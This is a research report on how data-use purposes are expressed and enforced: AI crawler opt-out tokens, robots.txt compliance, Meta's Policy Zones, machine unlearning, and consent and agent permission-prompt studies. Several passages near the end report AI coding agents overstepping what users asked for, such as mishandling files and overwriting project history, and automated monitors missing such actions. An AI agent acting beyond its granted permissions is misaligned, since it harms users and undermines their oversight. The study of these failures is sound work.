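*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes Microsoft's separate settings for training and grounding. A publisher can refuse training and still let Microsoft's Copilot assistant cite its articles. An intermediate option allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service it sells to other companies. Refusing grounding makes a site less visible in AI answers, but neither setting affects ordinary Bing listings.

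The change is risky for sites that rely on Microsoft's older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, which will stop working as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Sasson reports that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on every page. A publisher that tried the new setting on one article could therefore open its whole archive to grounding. Microsoft plans to offer such sites a temporary control from 15 December 2026 until the end of September 2027.

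OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that the company's existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It doesn't explain what happens when those controls conflict with the new token, for example if a site allows GPTBot but uses the token to refuse training. Meta has not committed to the token.

### Objections to the token

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. Kelley's draft has no formal standing because the working group has not adopted it. Cooper expects this may not matter, because a signal supported by the four largest search and AI companies could become the standard in practice. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects to that, calling the companies' early endorsement "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out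 token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

Springer also complains that the draft treats training as permitted unless a site objects. Springer is right about the practical effect, because the companies already train on pages whose owners have said nothing. Strictly, though, a site without the token has expressed no preference, and the vocabulary doesn't specify what should follow.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for websites, calls the token "window dressing". The companies have not promised to avoid open collections such as Common Crawl, or text that other people's scrapers collected. The British requirement has the same gap. Bannister still thinks the token is worth using alongside other controls. That seems fair, because one entry that four large companies follow saves a small site work.

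Cooper criticizes the draft for lacking an equally simple way to allow search but refuse training. Google and Microsoft run nearly all of the web search market and could have backed one. Cooper also objects that the draft has no token for grounding, although much of the industry's attention has moved from training to what models read when they answer.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

These promises extend a system that already depends on voluntary compliance, so crawlers' past behaviour is relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues put robots.txt files on websites they controlled and observed which AI crawlers obeyed them. Three of the 24 names on their list, including Google-Extended, do not belong to an actual crawler. Of the other 21, eight visited and could be tested. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ChatGPT-User, ClaudeBot and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Only Bytespider,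 which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, disobeyed.

This is encouraging about the large American companies, but we learn little from it about the rest. The researchers could not test 13 crawlers, including OAI-SearchBot and PerplexityBot. Some operators don't claim to comply with robots.txt. Meta, for instance, does not promise in its documentation that the crawler that fetches pages at a user's request will respect it. Such a crawler arguably acts for a person, much like a browser, but if it is exempt from robots.txt for that reason, a publisher can no longer refuse that use by naming the crawler in the file.

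Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a larger sample. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university in February and March 2025, and identified 130 bots that declared their names. On one busy site, they used three successively stricter versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. On other sites, they left the file unchanged and recorded how often bots read it.

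Bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, such as a ban on visiting certain pages, than milder ones. Search engine optimisation tools, which help sites improve their ranking, complied best, and search engine crawlers were among the worst. AI assistants and crawlers that collect AI training data were in between. Some categories, including AI search crawlers, rarely read robots.txt.

A few bots can dominate the averages for whole categories. Kim and colleagues grouped requests into sessions, each ending after five minutes of inactivity. YisouSpider and Applebot made about three quarters of the sessions attributed to known bots, while GPTBot and ClaudeBot together made less than 1%. A poor result for "search engine crawlers" may therefore reflect YisouSpider's behavior more than Googlebot's. Kim and colleagues also tested the three files one after another, and YisouSpider was unusually active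 in mid-March, so part of the apparent effect of a stricter file could be due to timing.

Infrequent requests for robots.txt are also weaker evidence of noncompliance than they seem. A crawler may keep a copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so it can make thousands of requests after a single check and still comply. According to a widely repeated figure from ScalePost, a company that tracks how AI systems use websites, robots.txt accounted for only 0.15% of roughly a billion requests by crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days (reported by Abu-Fadel). But that is about 1.5 million checks, or roughly 1,000 per day for each of the 50 or so publisher properties ScalePost tracked, far more than the four companies would need for each of their crawlers to check once a day.

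The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest, because Liu and colleagues tested a handful of AI crawlers, mostly from large companies, while Kim and colleagues studied a much more varied population. A publisher can reasonably expect robots.txt to work against GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but not against every bot. Neither study provides much evidence about bots that identify themselves as ordinary browsers.

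### How many sites use the controls

Liu and colleagues also examined 51,605 websites that had stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two years. More than 10% had explicitly disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt. The number jumped soon after companies announced the names of their AI crawlers and then grew slowly. A few sites later removed their restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals, and a small but growing number explicitly invited AI crawlers.

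Signals that name a use have been adopted much less widely when each owner has to add them by hand. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag that asks crawlers not to use a page for AI training. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites. Sites gain little from adding the tag because no major AI company has promised to follow it.

Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, are a line in robots.txt with separate entries for search, AI input and AI training. A version of the scheme also went to the IETF as *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). Cloudflare said it would add a line allowing search and refusing training for more than 3.8 million domains that already let it manage their robots.txt files. That figure shows how many domains a default can cover, but it doesn't measure how many owners made a deliberate choice or whether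 any AI company changed what it did with their pages.

Many of the people with the most at stake cannot use these controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, although most did not trust AI companies to obey it. Artists often publish through a hosting service that may not let them edit the file, in which case they depend on the host to change it and on the crawler to follow it.

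### What blocking costs

Sites that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. Marketing researchers Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic.

The finding casts doubt on the idea that a publisher can refuse AI uses and otherwise carry on as before. One possible explanation is that AI products send readers to the sites they cite, and a site that blocks their crawlers loses those visits. If so, publishers that block only training crawlers should lose less than those that also block search crawlers, which would be a strong argument for using separate crawlers for training and search. But sites choose whether and when to block, and a newspaper already losing readers to AI answers may be more likely to do so, so the finding is better treated as a warning about possible losses than as a forecast for any particular site.

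### Blocking at the edge and proving identity

A publisher that does not want to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt can enforce access control by blocking their requests. It usually does this through a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare's that receives requests before they reach the site. The proxy responds to unwanted crawlers with an error, a test to check that the visitor is human, or a page of fake content.

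Liu and colleagues found that edge blocking protected sites better than robots.txt, but that the services' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete. The services also could not stop training by Google, Meta and the data company Webz.io. A proxy can keep pages from Google only by blocking Googlebot, and the site then loses its place in search. Edge blocking therefore works best against companies that already use separate crawlers for different uses. A site's general bot protection may also block an AI search crawler that the owner wanted to admit.

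The proxy also has to identify who sent each request. A crawler identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy, and Kim and colleagues attribute some apparent violations by well-behaved bots to impostors using those bots' names. A site can compare the request's network address with a list published by the operator, but Liu and colleagues found such lists for only nine of the 21 actual crawlers in their table. Anthropic and Perplexity were among the operators without a list at the time. Blocking addresses alone doesn't stop a determined scraper, which can switch to new ones.

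Cryptographic signatures are a better way to check a crawler's identity, and another IETF group is working on a method called Web Bot Auth that uses them. The crawler's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. The crawler signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the site's name and an expiry time. The site then checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the crawler's name but cannot produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one site's traffic will not work on another.

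A signature proves who sent a request but doesn't show what the content will be used for. If OpenAI signs GPTBot's requests with one key and OAI-SearchBot's with another, a site can reliably admit search and refuse training at the point of access. If a company uses one signed crawler for both purposes, the site can confirm only that the request came from that company. Scrapers can also leave their requests unsigned and pose as human visitors, and a site that blocked all unsigned traffic would block its readers too.

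### What a server log leaves out

All these measurements record who fetched a page, when, and from what address. They work well for separate crawlers because a forbidden visit is a breach. They cannot test compliance with the new training token in the same way, because Google's and Microsoft's crawlers will still fetch the lawn-care articles for search, whether or not the companies also train on them.

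A publisher could test for training by planting an invented phrase in an article, refusing permission to train on it, and later checking whether a model can complete the phrase. A correct completion would suggest that the model was trained on the article, though it might have learned the phrase from a copy on another site. Failure to complete the phrase would prove very little, because models learn from a lot of text that they never repeat.

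## Engineering reports on purposes inside company systems

To use data only for a stated purpose, a company must know where its copies of the data are and what its programs do with them. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team warned in an internal memo that the company lacked this knowledge. The news site Motherboard obtained the memo and reported on it in 2022.

### The 2021 Facebook memo

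In a memo, Facebook engineers compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The company had mixed data from its own products, data from other companies and sensitive data in open internal systems, and the engineers had no good way to separate them again. They wrote that Facebook therefore couldn't confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

This affected a planned Facebook product, known internally as Basic Ads, that would let people withdraw almost all their data from the company's advertising systems. According to the memo, it had to be ready in Europe by January 2022, but it had not launched when Motherboard published its report.

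A Facebook spokesperson said that the memo did not describe the company's existing processes and controls, and so did not show any breach of privacy law. But two employees whom Facebook made available to Motherboard said that the company did not have technical control over every piece of data. They added that Facebook could already flag the data of people who had opted out of having it used for advertising, and that the flag stayed with the data.

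The memo is good evidence of the problem because the engineers wrote it for colleagues rather than the public, and the two employees partly confirmed it. But the engineers were also asking for a change in how Facebook handled data, which gave them a reason to stress the gaps. They did not estimate how often data had been put to a forbidden use.

### Storing purposes in the database

Database researchers at IBM had proposed a remedy almost twenty years earlier. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) outlined a database that stores the permitted purposes next to the personal data.

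The paper's example is an online bookseller. One customer, Alice, lets it use her data only for her purchase, while another, Bob, also allows use for registration and book recommendations. The database marks each customer's records with the purposes that customer accepted. For each purpose and type of data, separate tables list which staff or applications may read the data, who outside the company may receive it, and how long the company may keep it.

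Every query includes a purpose, and the database first checks whether the sender may use the requested fields for it. While the query runs, it can read only records marked for that purpose, so a query for recommendations returns Bob's orders but not Alice's. Afterwards, the database compares the results with the usual pattern for such queries. A customer service employee who tries to copy every customer's email address would pass the first two checks, because customer service needs those addresses to answer questions about orders. The third check would flag the attempt if the department normally reads fewer than 1,000 records a day.

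Agrawal and colleagues suggest planting fake customers in the database as a further safeguard. If one of them receives an unexpected email, someone has probably stolen the addresses.

The database also deletes data after the longest period that any of the data's purposes allows. It removes Alice's order after a month but keeps Bob's for ten years. A customer who agrees to one more use may therefore be agreeing to much longer storage.

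### Masking by purpose

If a system hides data only after a query has run, people can still infer it from the results. *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases* (LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues, 2004) describes a search for patients with hepatitis. One patient has allowed the hospital to disclose his name but not his illness. If an application blanks out the illness in the results, his name still appears, and anyone who knows what the search was for can tell that he has hepatitis.

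Their system avoids this by rewriting the query before the database runs it. The rewritten query treats each forbidden cell as null, the database's marker for a missing value. A null doesn't match "hepatitis", so a search for that illness doesn't return the patient. A charity and the billing office can query the same table and see different cells, depending on what each patient has agreed to. The system infers the purpose from the application that sends the query, so the hospital doesn't have to change its software.

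LeFevre and colleagues report that this masking added little time in their experiments and often made queries faster, because the restrictions left fewer rows to process. But masking makes some results misleading. A search for patients who are over 50 or not over 50 should return everyone, but it omits patients whose age is masked. An average age includes only the patients whose ages are not masked.

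Purpose never became a standard part of commercial databases. The problems that Agrawal and colleagues left open suggest likely reasons. Engineers had spent years making databases fetch records quickly, and this design added a privacy check to each fetch. Critics already considered the available language for privacy policies either too complex or too limited. To delete a record completely, a company would also have to remove it from logs and past checkpoints without losing the ability to recover from a crash.

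The 2004 experiments weaken the objection about speed. The 2002 design has a more basic limitation. Like other checks made at the moment of access, it does not cover copies of the data stored elsewhere, and Facebook's problem was with data that had already spread.

### How Policy Zones works

Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure is a set of tools for finding, tracing and restricting data across the company. Its enforcement system, Policy Zones, applies information flow control, so restrictions extend to data derived from the original. Meta (2024) says it previously relied on access lists and on individual checks written into its code. That approach required each data set to serve a single purpose, and engineers had to keep auditing the checks as the code changed.

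Meta illustrates several of the steps with religious views on Facebook Dating. Users can state their religion in their profiles, and Meta uses it to suggest matches but promises not to use it to personalise other Facebook products.

Engineers first have to find and label the data. Meta (2025), a post on cataloguing data, reports over 100 million schemas (descriptions of how data is structured) across more than 100 data systems. Meta began this work a decade earlier. A field called "religious_views" is easy to recognise, but a 64-bit number could be a user's ID or a time. Software samples the data and predicts a label, which a developer can correct. If the prediction's confidence is high enough, the software can assign the label automatically.

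Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a newer labelling system that combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules settle about 85% of cases in milliseconds. The model handles the remaining 15%, which are new or ambiguous, using roughly 400 times as much computing power. When the model finds a stable pattern, engineers can turn it into another rule. A person must approve any rule that could weaken protection.

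Labelling errors affect every later step. A field called "age" may contain a person's age or how long a server should keep a temporary file. Confusing the two could leave personal data unprotected or restrict a harmless technical process. Meta found that one classifier achieved high overall accuracy by labelling almost everything as non-sensitive, while missing many examples of a rare sensitive category. The company now tracks each category separately but does not publish the error rates.

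The next step is to trace the data's lineage, meaning where it came from and where it goes. Meta (2025) describes how its software compares samples of the data entering a web system with what the system later writes to logs and databases. If a user enters "Atheist" and the same word appears in a log, the match is strong evidence of a flow. If a program instead converts "Catholic, Christian" into the number 2, nothing matches, and the software can report only a possible flow for a person to review.

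Tracing is easier in the data warehouse, the central store that Meta uses for analysis and AI training. Most programs there use SQL, a standard database language, so software can identify the tables each query reads and fills. For AI, the software reads the settings of each training job, which list the input data and the resulting model. Jha and Aydin (2026) report in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* that Meta's map of these connections contains billions of links.

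Engineers use the map to decide where to place checks. When a web request loads data about religious views, they give the request the same label as the data, which creates a zone. Policy Zones then checks where the request sends data, including through other functions it calls. If the request writes to an unlabelled log, the engineers can label the log so that the same restrictions apply to it, remove the write, or record an exception if the religious data does not reach the log.

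A similar check applies to batch jobs, which process large tables, often on a schedule. Meta (2025) describes two services for this check. The first examines the whole query to determine whether the labels on its source tables permit its purpose and whether its output table has the required labels. If the query passes, the service issues a signed token. The second service controls access to individual tables. It used to receive only separate requests to read one table or write to another, but the token now shows that the first service has approved the data flow between them.

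Blocking every violation immediately would break working products, so engineers start Policy Zones in logging mode, which records violations without stopping them. After dealing with those violations, they turn on blocking, and the system then stops any new code that sends the data outside its zone. Labeled data can still reach a forbidden use in logging mode, so a label alone doesn't prove that the data is protected.

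Labels can also spread too far, for instance when a job reads a labelled table but uses nothing sensitive from it. Engineers can then remove the label from the output through an exception Meta calls reclassification, its version of declassification. Depending on the label, the grounds may include an expert review or differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide any one person's contribution.

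Meta originally wrote more elaborate rules that needed few such exceptions, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked their work. The company switched to simple labels and handled finer distinctions through reclassification. This made the system easier to use, but many of the difficult decisions about purpose are now made as exceptions, and Meta doesn't say how many it has granted.

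### Scale, cost and coverage

Policy Zones now controls access to millions of data sets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, according to Meta. The company's batch systems perform trillions of checks an hour on whether users have consented to particular uses. These figures show that a very large company can check purposes routinely, which answers one doubt about Hippocratic databases.

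Meta reports that integration took years and that a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. At first, the checks used far too much computing power for its busiest systems. Later changes made them ten times as efficient, but Meta gives no starting figure, so it is unclear how much computing power they still use. Few companies could take on a comparable project, although most also have far fewer systems to connect.

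Coverage is also incomplete. Some warehouse jobs run ordinary program code, which is harder to analyse than SQL, and Meta still keeps the data for some of these jobs in separate silos. As of 2024, systems without Policy Zones used the older checks. The web systems and the warehouse also run different versions of Policy Zones, so Meta needs another process to make their restrictions match. In *Policy Zones*, Waye (2025) lists keeping labels consistent across systems among the main challenges.

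Researchers have designed systems with more precise restrictions. *Shai* (2018) attaches a policy to each source of incoming data and applies it to everything derived from that source, so two items of the same type can have different rules. The paper reports almost no slowdown while the system runs. *Picachv* (2025) sets policies for individual cells in a table. Each policy specifies how a program must sanitise the cell's value before disclosing it, and the paper uses formal verification to establish that the system enforces these policies.

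*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes rules of this kind for databases that AI agents use. In one example, the database withholds from public users any statistic based on fewer than three people. An agent could then write its own queries without having to apply the restriction itself. But Meta's experience with elaborate rules suggests that a precise policy in any of the three designs would be of limited use if engineers couldn't tell why it blocked them.

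### What outsiders can confirm

Nearly all the evidence on Policy Zones comes from Meta's own engineers. Their description of how it works is fairly credible, partly because it includes failures and unfinished work. Marsala (2025), *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, is a conference talk about early versions and why some approaches did not work. But an accurate description can still leave out how often the system fails.

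An outside auditor would want to know how many sensitive fields lack a label, how much labelled data is still in logging mode, and who approved each exception. Some of the necessary records exist. The 2026 labelling system stores the evidence and rule version behind each decision, and Meta used these records to reconstruct why one data set had received its label.

Meta's posts on Policy Zones describe internal monitoring but cite no outside audit. Meta reports that it worked with others in the security community to audit the design and implementation of Private Processing, a different system that runs AI on private messages. That work is not evidence of whether Policy Zones keeps data within its permitted purposes.

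Even a favourable audit would show only that data stayed within the purposes Meta had configured. For example, Meta allows message delivery times to be used in training spam filters. Policy Zones can keep those records out of an advertising model, but a regulator or court would still have to decide whether spam filtering is compatible with the reason people used Messenger.

### Why training is the hard boundary

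Meta applies Policy Zones to AI training by giving each model a "model type" that identifies its business purpose. A spam filter's type, for example, has the label for messaging data. When a training job reads labelled data, the job takes on the label and passes it to the model it produces. Engineers can override the inferred label, so the protection depends partly on how accurately they describe the job.

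Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how Meta extended this approach to interactions with its AI assistant through smart glasses. Software traces the data from the web servers to the warehouse and on to any models trained on it. A training job that uses protected data can start only if the rules permit its purpose for every data set in the job. In 2026 Meta planned to use its combination of rules and language models to check the boundaries between purposes as well as to label data.

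The label on a finished model applies to the whole model. During training, each batch of examples slightly changes very many parameters, and later batches change the same parameters again. No single parameter contains one person's religion, so software cannot mask that information the way it would mask a cell in a database.

This causes little trouble for a model that only ranks matches on Facebook Dating, because the whole model serves the purpose users gave the data for. A general assistant serves many other purposes, so the practical choice is to exclude the data before training.

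Sometimes a company learns of a problem with its training data only after it has trained a model, when a person withdraws consent or a regulator orders the model deleted. The most reliable remedy short of abandoning the model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. This can cost about as much as the original training, and the company may also have to replace other models built from the first one. Lineage records help identify the affected models but do not reduce the cost of retraining.

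Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. One method is to train several models on separate portions of the data and combine their answers. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model that used it. This is hard to apply to large language models, which benefit from learning from all the data together. The more common method for them is to train the finished model a little further so that it performs worse on the unwanted material, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

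A model can retain material that it appears to have forgotten when tested. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues rounded the parameters of models that had undergone unlearning to four bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. When the unlearning methods were designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% afterwards. These methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely erased the difference from the original model. A company that tested only the full-precision version could report in good faith that it had removed the data, then release a compressed version that still contained most of it.

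## Surveys and user experiments on permission prompts

A system such as Policy Zones can enforce a purpose only after someone has chosen it. On a consent notice or an account-access screen, the user makes that choice, usually in a few seconds and while trying to do something else. Researchers have tested how well people choose under these conditions by varying the prompt and recording the answers.

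### Separate switches on consent notices

European websites generally need consent for advertising and analytics cookies, and the GDPR discourages a single yes that covers several purposes. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes three experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. In one, the researchers showed each of nine notices to about 4,000 visitors. Some notices had a checkbox for each purpose, such as analytics, social media or marketing.

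When the boxes for each purpose started empty, fewer than 0.1% of visitors accepted every purpose, and between 1% and 4% accepted at least one. When the boxes were already ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted them all. Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices, gave the researchers about three million records from 2,000 other sites. Among people who answered those notices, 5.6% accepted everything when the boxes started empty and 98.8% did when they started ticked. Site owners had chosen these designs, so this was not an experiment, but the gap is very large. Even when a notice offers a separate choice for every purpose, the recorded answers can mostly reflect the default settings.

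Visitors who saw only matching "Accept" and "Decline" buttons accepted more often than they declined. People may therefore consent to a bundle of purposes when they would not consent to each one separately. But accepting everything took one click on that notice and several on the notice with empty boxes, so some of the difference between the two notices could be due to effort.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested whether people consent more often when refusing is harder than accepting. A browser extension showed consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States during their ordinary browsing and collected 1,280 responses. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy rules, puts the effect at 20 to 30 points.

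Listing the purposes on the first page, next to the "accept all" and "reject all" buttons, lowered acceptance by about 9 percentage points. But participants accepted some purposes or companies and refused others in only 17 of the 1,280 responses (1.3%). The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and Nouwens and colleagues expected them to cope better than the average user.

Many people also misunderstand what refusing does. Of 94 visitors to the German site who explained what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Only a very small fraction of visitors took this survey, so the proportions are rough. Someone who believes that refusing will block access to the site faces a bundled choice, even if the site would have stayed open to them.

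### Access screens and stated reasons

Account-access screens and the scopes behind them describe kinds of access, not the reasons for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much such descriptions leave out. Three people labelled 120 AI agent tools by their consequences, such as sending, deleting or spending. Yan then tried to recover the labels from broad read, write and admin categories like those in OAuth scopes. This got the full set of labels right for only 17% of the tools, compared with 73% when a language model read each tool's description.

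A 2012 study of Android users found that few people notice or understand the permission screens that appear when they install an app, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Some phone prompts include the developer's reason for wanting access, but the phone cannot prevent the app from using that access for other purposes.

A convincing reason could lead people to share data that the task does not need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people in the United States were asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. They first picked the data it would need for certain requests, such as booking a flight, and then decided what it could share. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, compared with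 about 38% when they recognised it as unnecessary. People who are more willing to share data may also be more likely to judge it necessary, so the belief may not account for the whole difference.

### Approval fatigue

Users typically see a consent notice once per site, but an agent may prompt them for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

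The second post also describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Still, one would expect fatigue to cause such a decline.

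For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

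Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval by the user played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a user might be asked to approve running a setup script without seeing what it does.

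### Finer choices and more frequent ones

These results suggest that the trade-off between precision and care depends less on how many choices a prompt contains than on how often prompts appear. According to *SoK*, the exact number of choices on a consent notice made no difference to consent, whereas Anthropic's testers became much less careful as they saw more prompts. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. Some plan rejections probably concerned quality rather than safety, but they show that people will reject a prompt when it covers something they care about.

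A prompt can also help by reminding people what they asked for. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers act as reviewers of an agent's work. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but the agent has copied the full invoices into the attachment. A conventional prompt shows an approved recipient and a harmless-looking file name. The fullest version also quotes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment came from the full invoices.

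Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24% with the fullest one. The fullest prompt also slightly reduced approvals of legitimate requests, from 92% to 86%. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%. Each version had only 20 participants, so the further drop to 24% could be chance. Most of the benefit came from giving people the facts, including the purpose, rather than from arranging them well.

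But the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At that rate, someone who reviewed 100 requests a day would spend almost an hour on them, and would probably become less attentive. Such prompts are practical only if something else handles the routine requests.

### Defaults fixed by rule

One solution is for a law or a designer to settle the routine cases in advance. In the consent experiments, changing the default state of a few boxes altered the outcome far more than most people's deliberate choices did. For agents, a common equivalent is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent may act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A mail provider could similarly make an agent's access read-only by default and end it when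 the task is done.

One objection to setting rules in advance is that whoever writes them can't foresee every task. A sandbox protects the rest of a computer from a programming agent, but it does little for someone whose agent has to read their mail to find an invoice. Defaults also don't show what people want, so whoever sets one has to justify it on other grounds, and someone has to enforce it. When Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British sites in 2019, only 12.6% made refusing everything as easy as accepting everything.

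Yan had 113 people who did not work in software each supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second saw only the actions that a model had flagged. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

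The people who wrote rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve each action and 54% in the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action.

Writing rules may have made people more lenient, but it is unclear why. People who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts for it, so those who did answer prompts may have been more permissive. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in the group. Either way, users' own rules can't replace a good default when most of those rules are "ask me later".

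### Permissions inferred by software

The other solution is for software to predict what the user would permit. Wu and colleagues used their participants' answers to build a system that predicts whether a person would share a given piece of data for a given request. A language model received the person's age range, education, attitudes to privacy and earlier decisions, along with suggestions from a second model that looked for people with similar answers.

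The system was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15% of the requests that people had refused and refused 15% of those they had allowed. Limiting it to high-confidence decisions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then decided only 26% of requests and left the rest to the user. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that always said yes would have been more accurate than the predictor was for a new user. The test also included only answers of "always share" or "never share", which left out more than half of all answers. In those, participants had asked the assistant to check again next time, and their wishes are probably hardest to predict in such cases.

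The errors were concentrated where they matter, including in payment details, which the predictor judged correctly only 59% of the time. Its errors there were usually to withhold details that the person would have shared. It was right 49% of the time for one participant, who shared freely for travel and health but often refused for finance and shopping. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the participant's habits in one area of life to another. If so, it treated consent given in one context as consent in another, which is a kind of repurposing.

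Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's careless choices. All but 3% of the participants at least once shared data that a task did not require. A predictor trained on such choices learns what people tend to allow, which may be more than the purpose needs.

Anthropic's automated check avoids some of this by comparing each action with what the user asked for. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic had not found a rewording of the check's instructions that fixed this without making the check worse overall. Michael and Roesner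 (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, add that such checks give users little insight or control.

### Choices in studies and choices at work

People's statements about their choices are a poor guide to how often they make them. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 33% said they customised their cookie settings, but users in the browser experiment did so in only 1.3% of responses. Yan's participants also said beforehand which actions they would never allow, but when the agent later asked the rule-writing group about 56 such actions, they approved 24.

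Surveys are more useful for finding out what people consider sensitive, and experiments for comparing two prompts. The absolute rates depend heavily on the setting. Half the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, which should have kept participants alert, whereas at work a dangerous request may come after hundreds of harmless ones. But programmers may protect a real project more carefully than a mock one.

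Records from real work cover people who have something at stake. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic did not assign users to either mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each mode and for what work.

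## Case records of repurposed data and the penalties

Someone who reads a prompt carefully and agrees to one use of their data still depends on the company to keep to it. Settlements, court filings and press reports describe cases in which a company used data for something else, and others in which people only suspected it had. Most of the settled cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator. The FTC's main law forbids unfair and deceptive practices but has no principle of purpose limitation, so the FTC usually has to show that a company told people one thing about their data and did another.

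### Phone numbers given for security

From November 2015 to March 2018, Facebook asked users for phone numbers to set up security measures such as two-factor authentication, in which the site texts a code to anyone logging in. Facebook did not effectively disclose that it would also use the numbers for advertising, according to the complaint quoted in World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*.

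Outsiders could test for this use because Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of phone numbers and shows their advertisements to the matching accounts. In 2018, researchers at Northeastern University and Princeton gave Facebook a phone number only for two-factor authentication and found that advertisers could target the account through it. Gulf News' *$5b fine and yet Facebook is smiling* credits academics and the press with identifying the misuse first.

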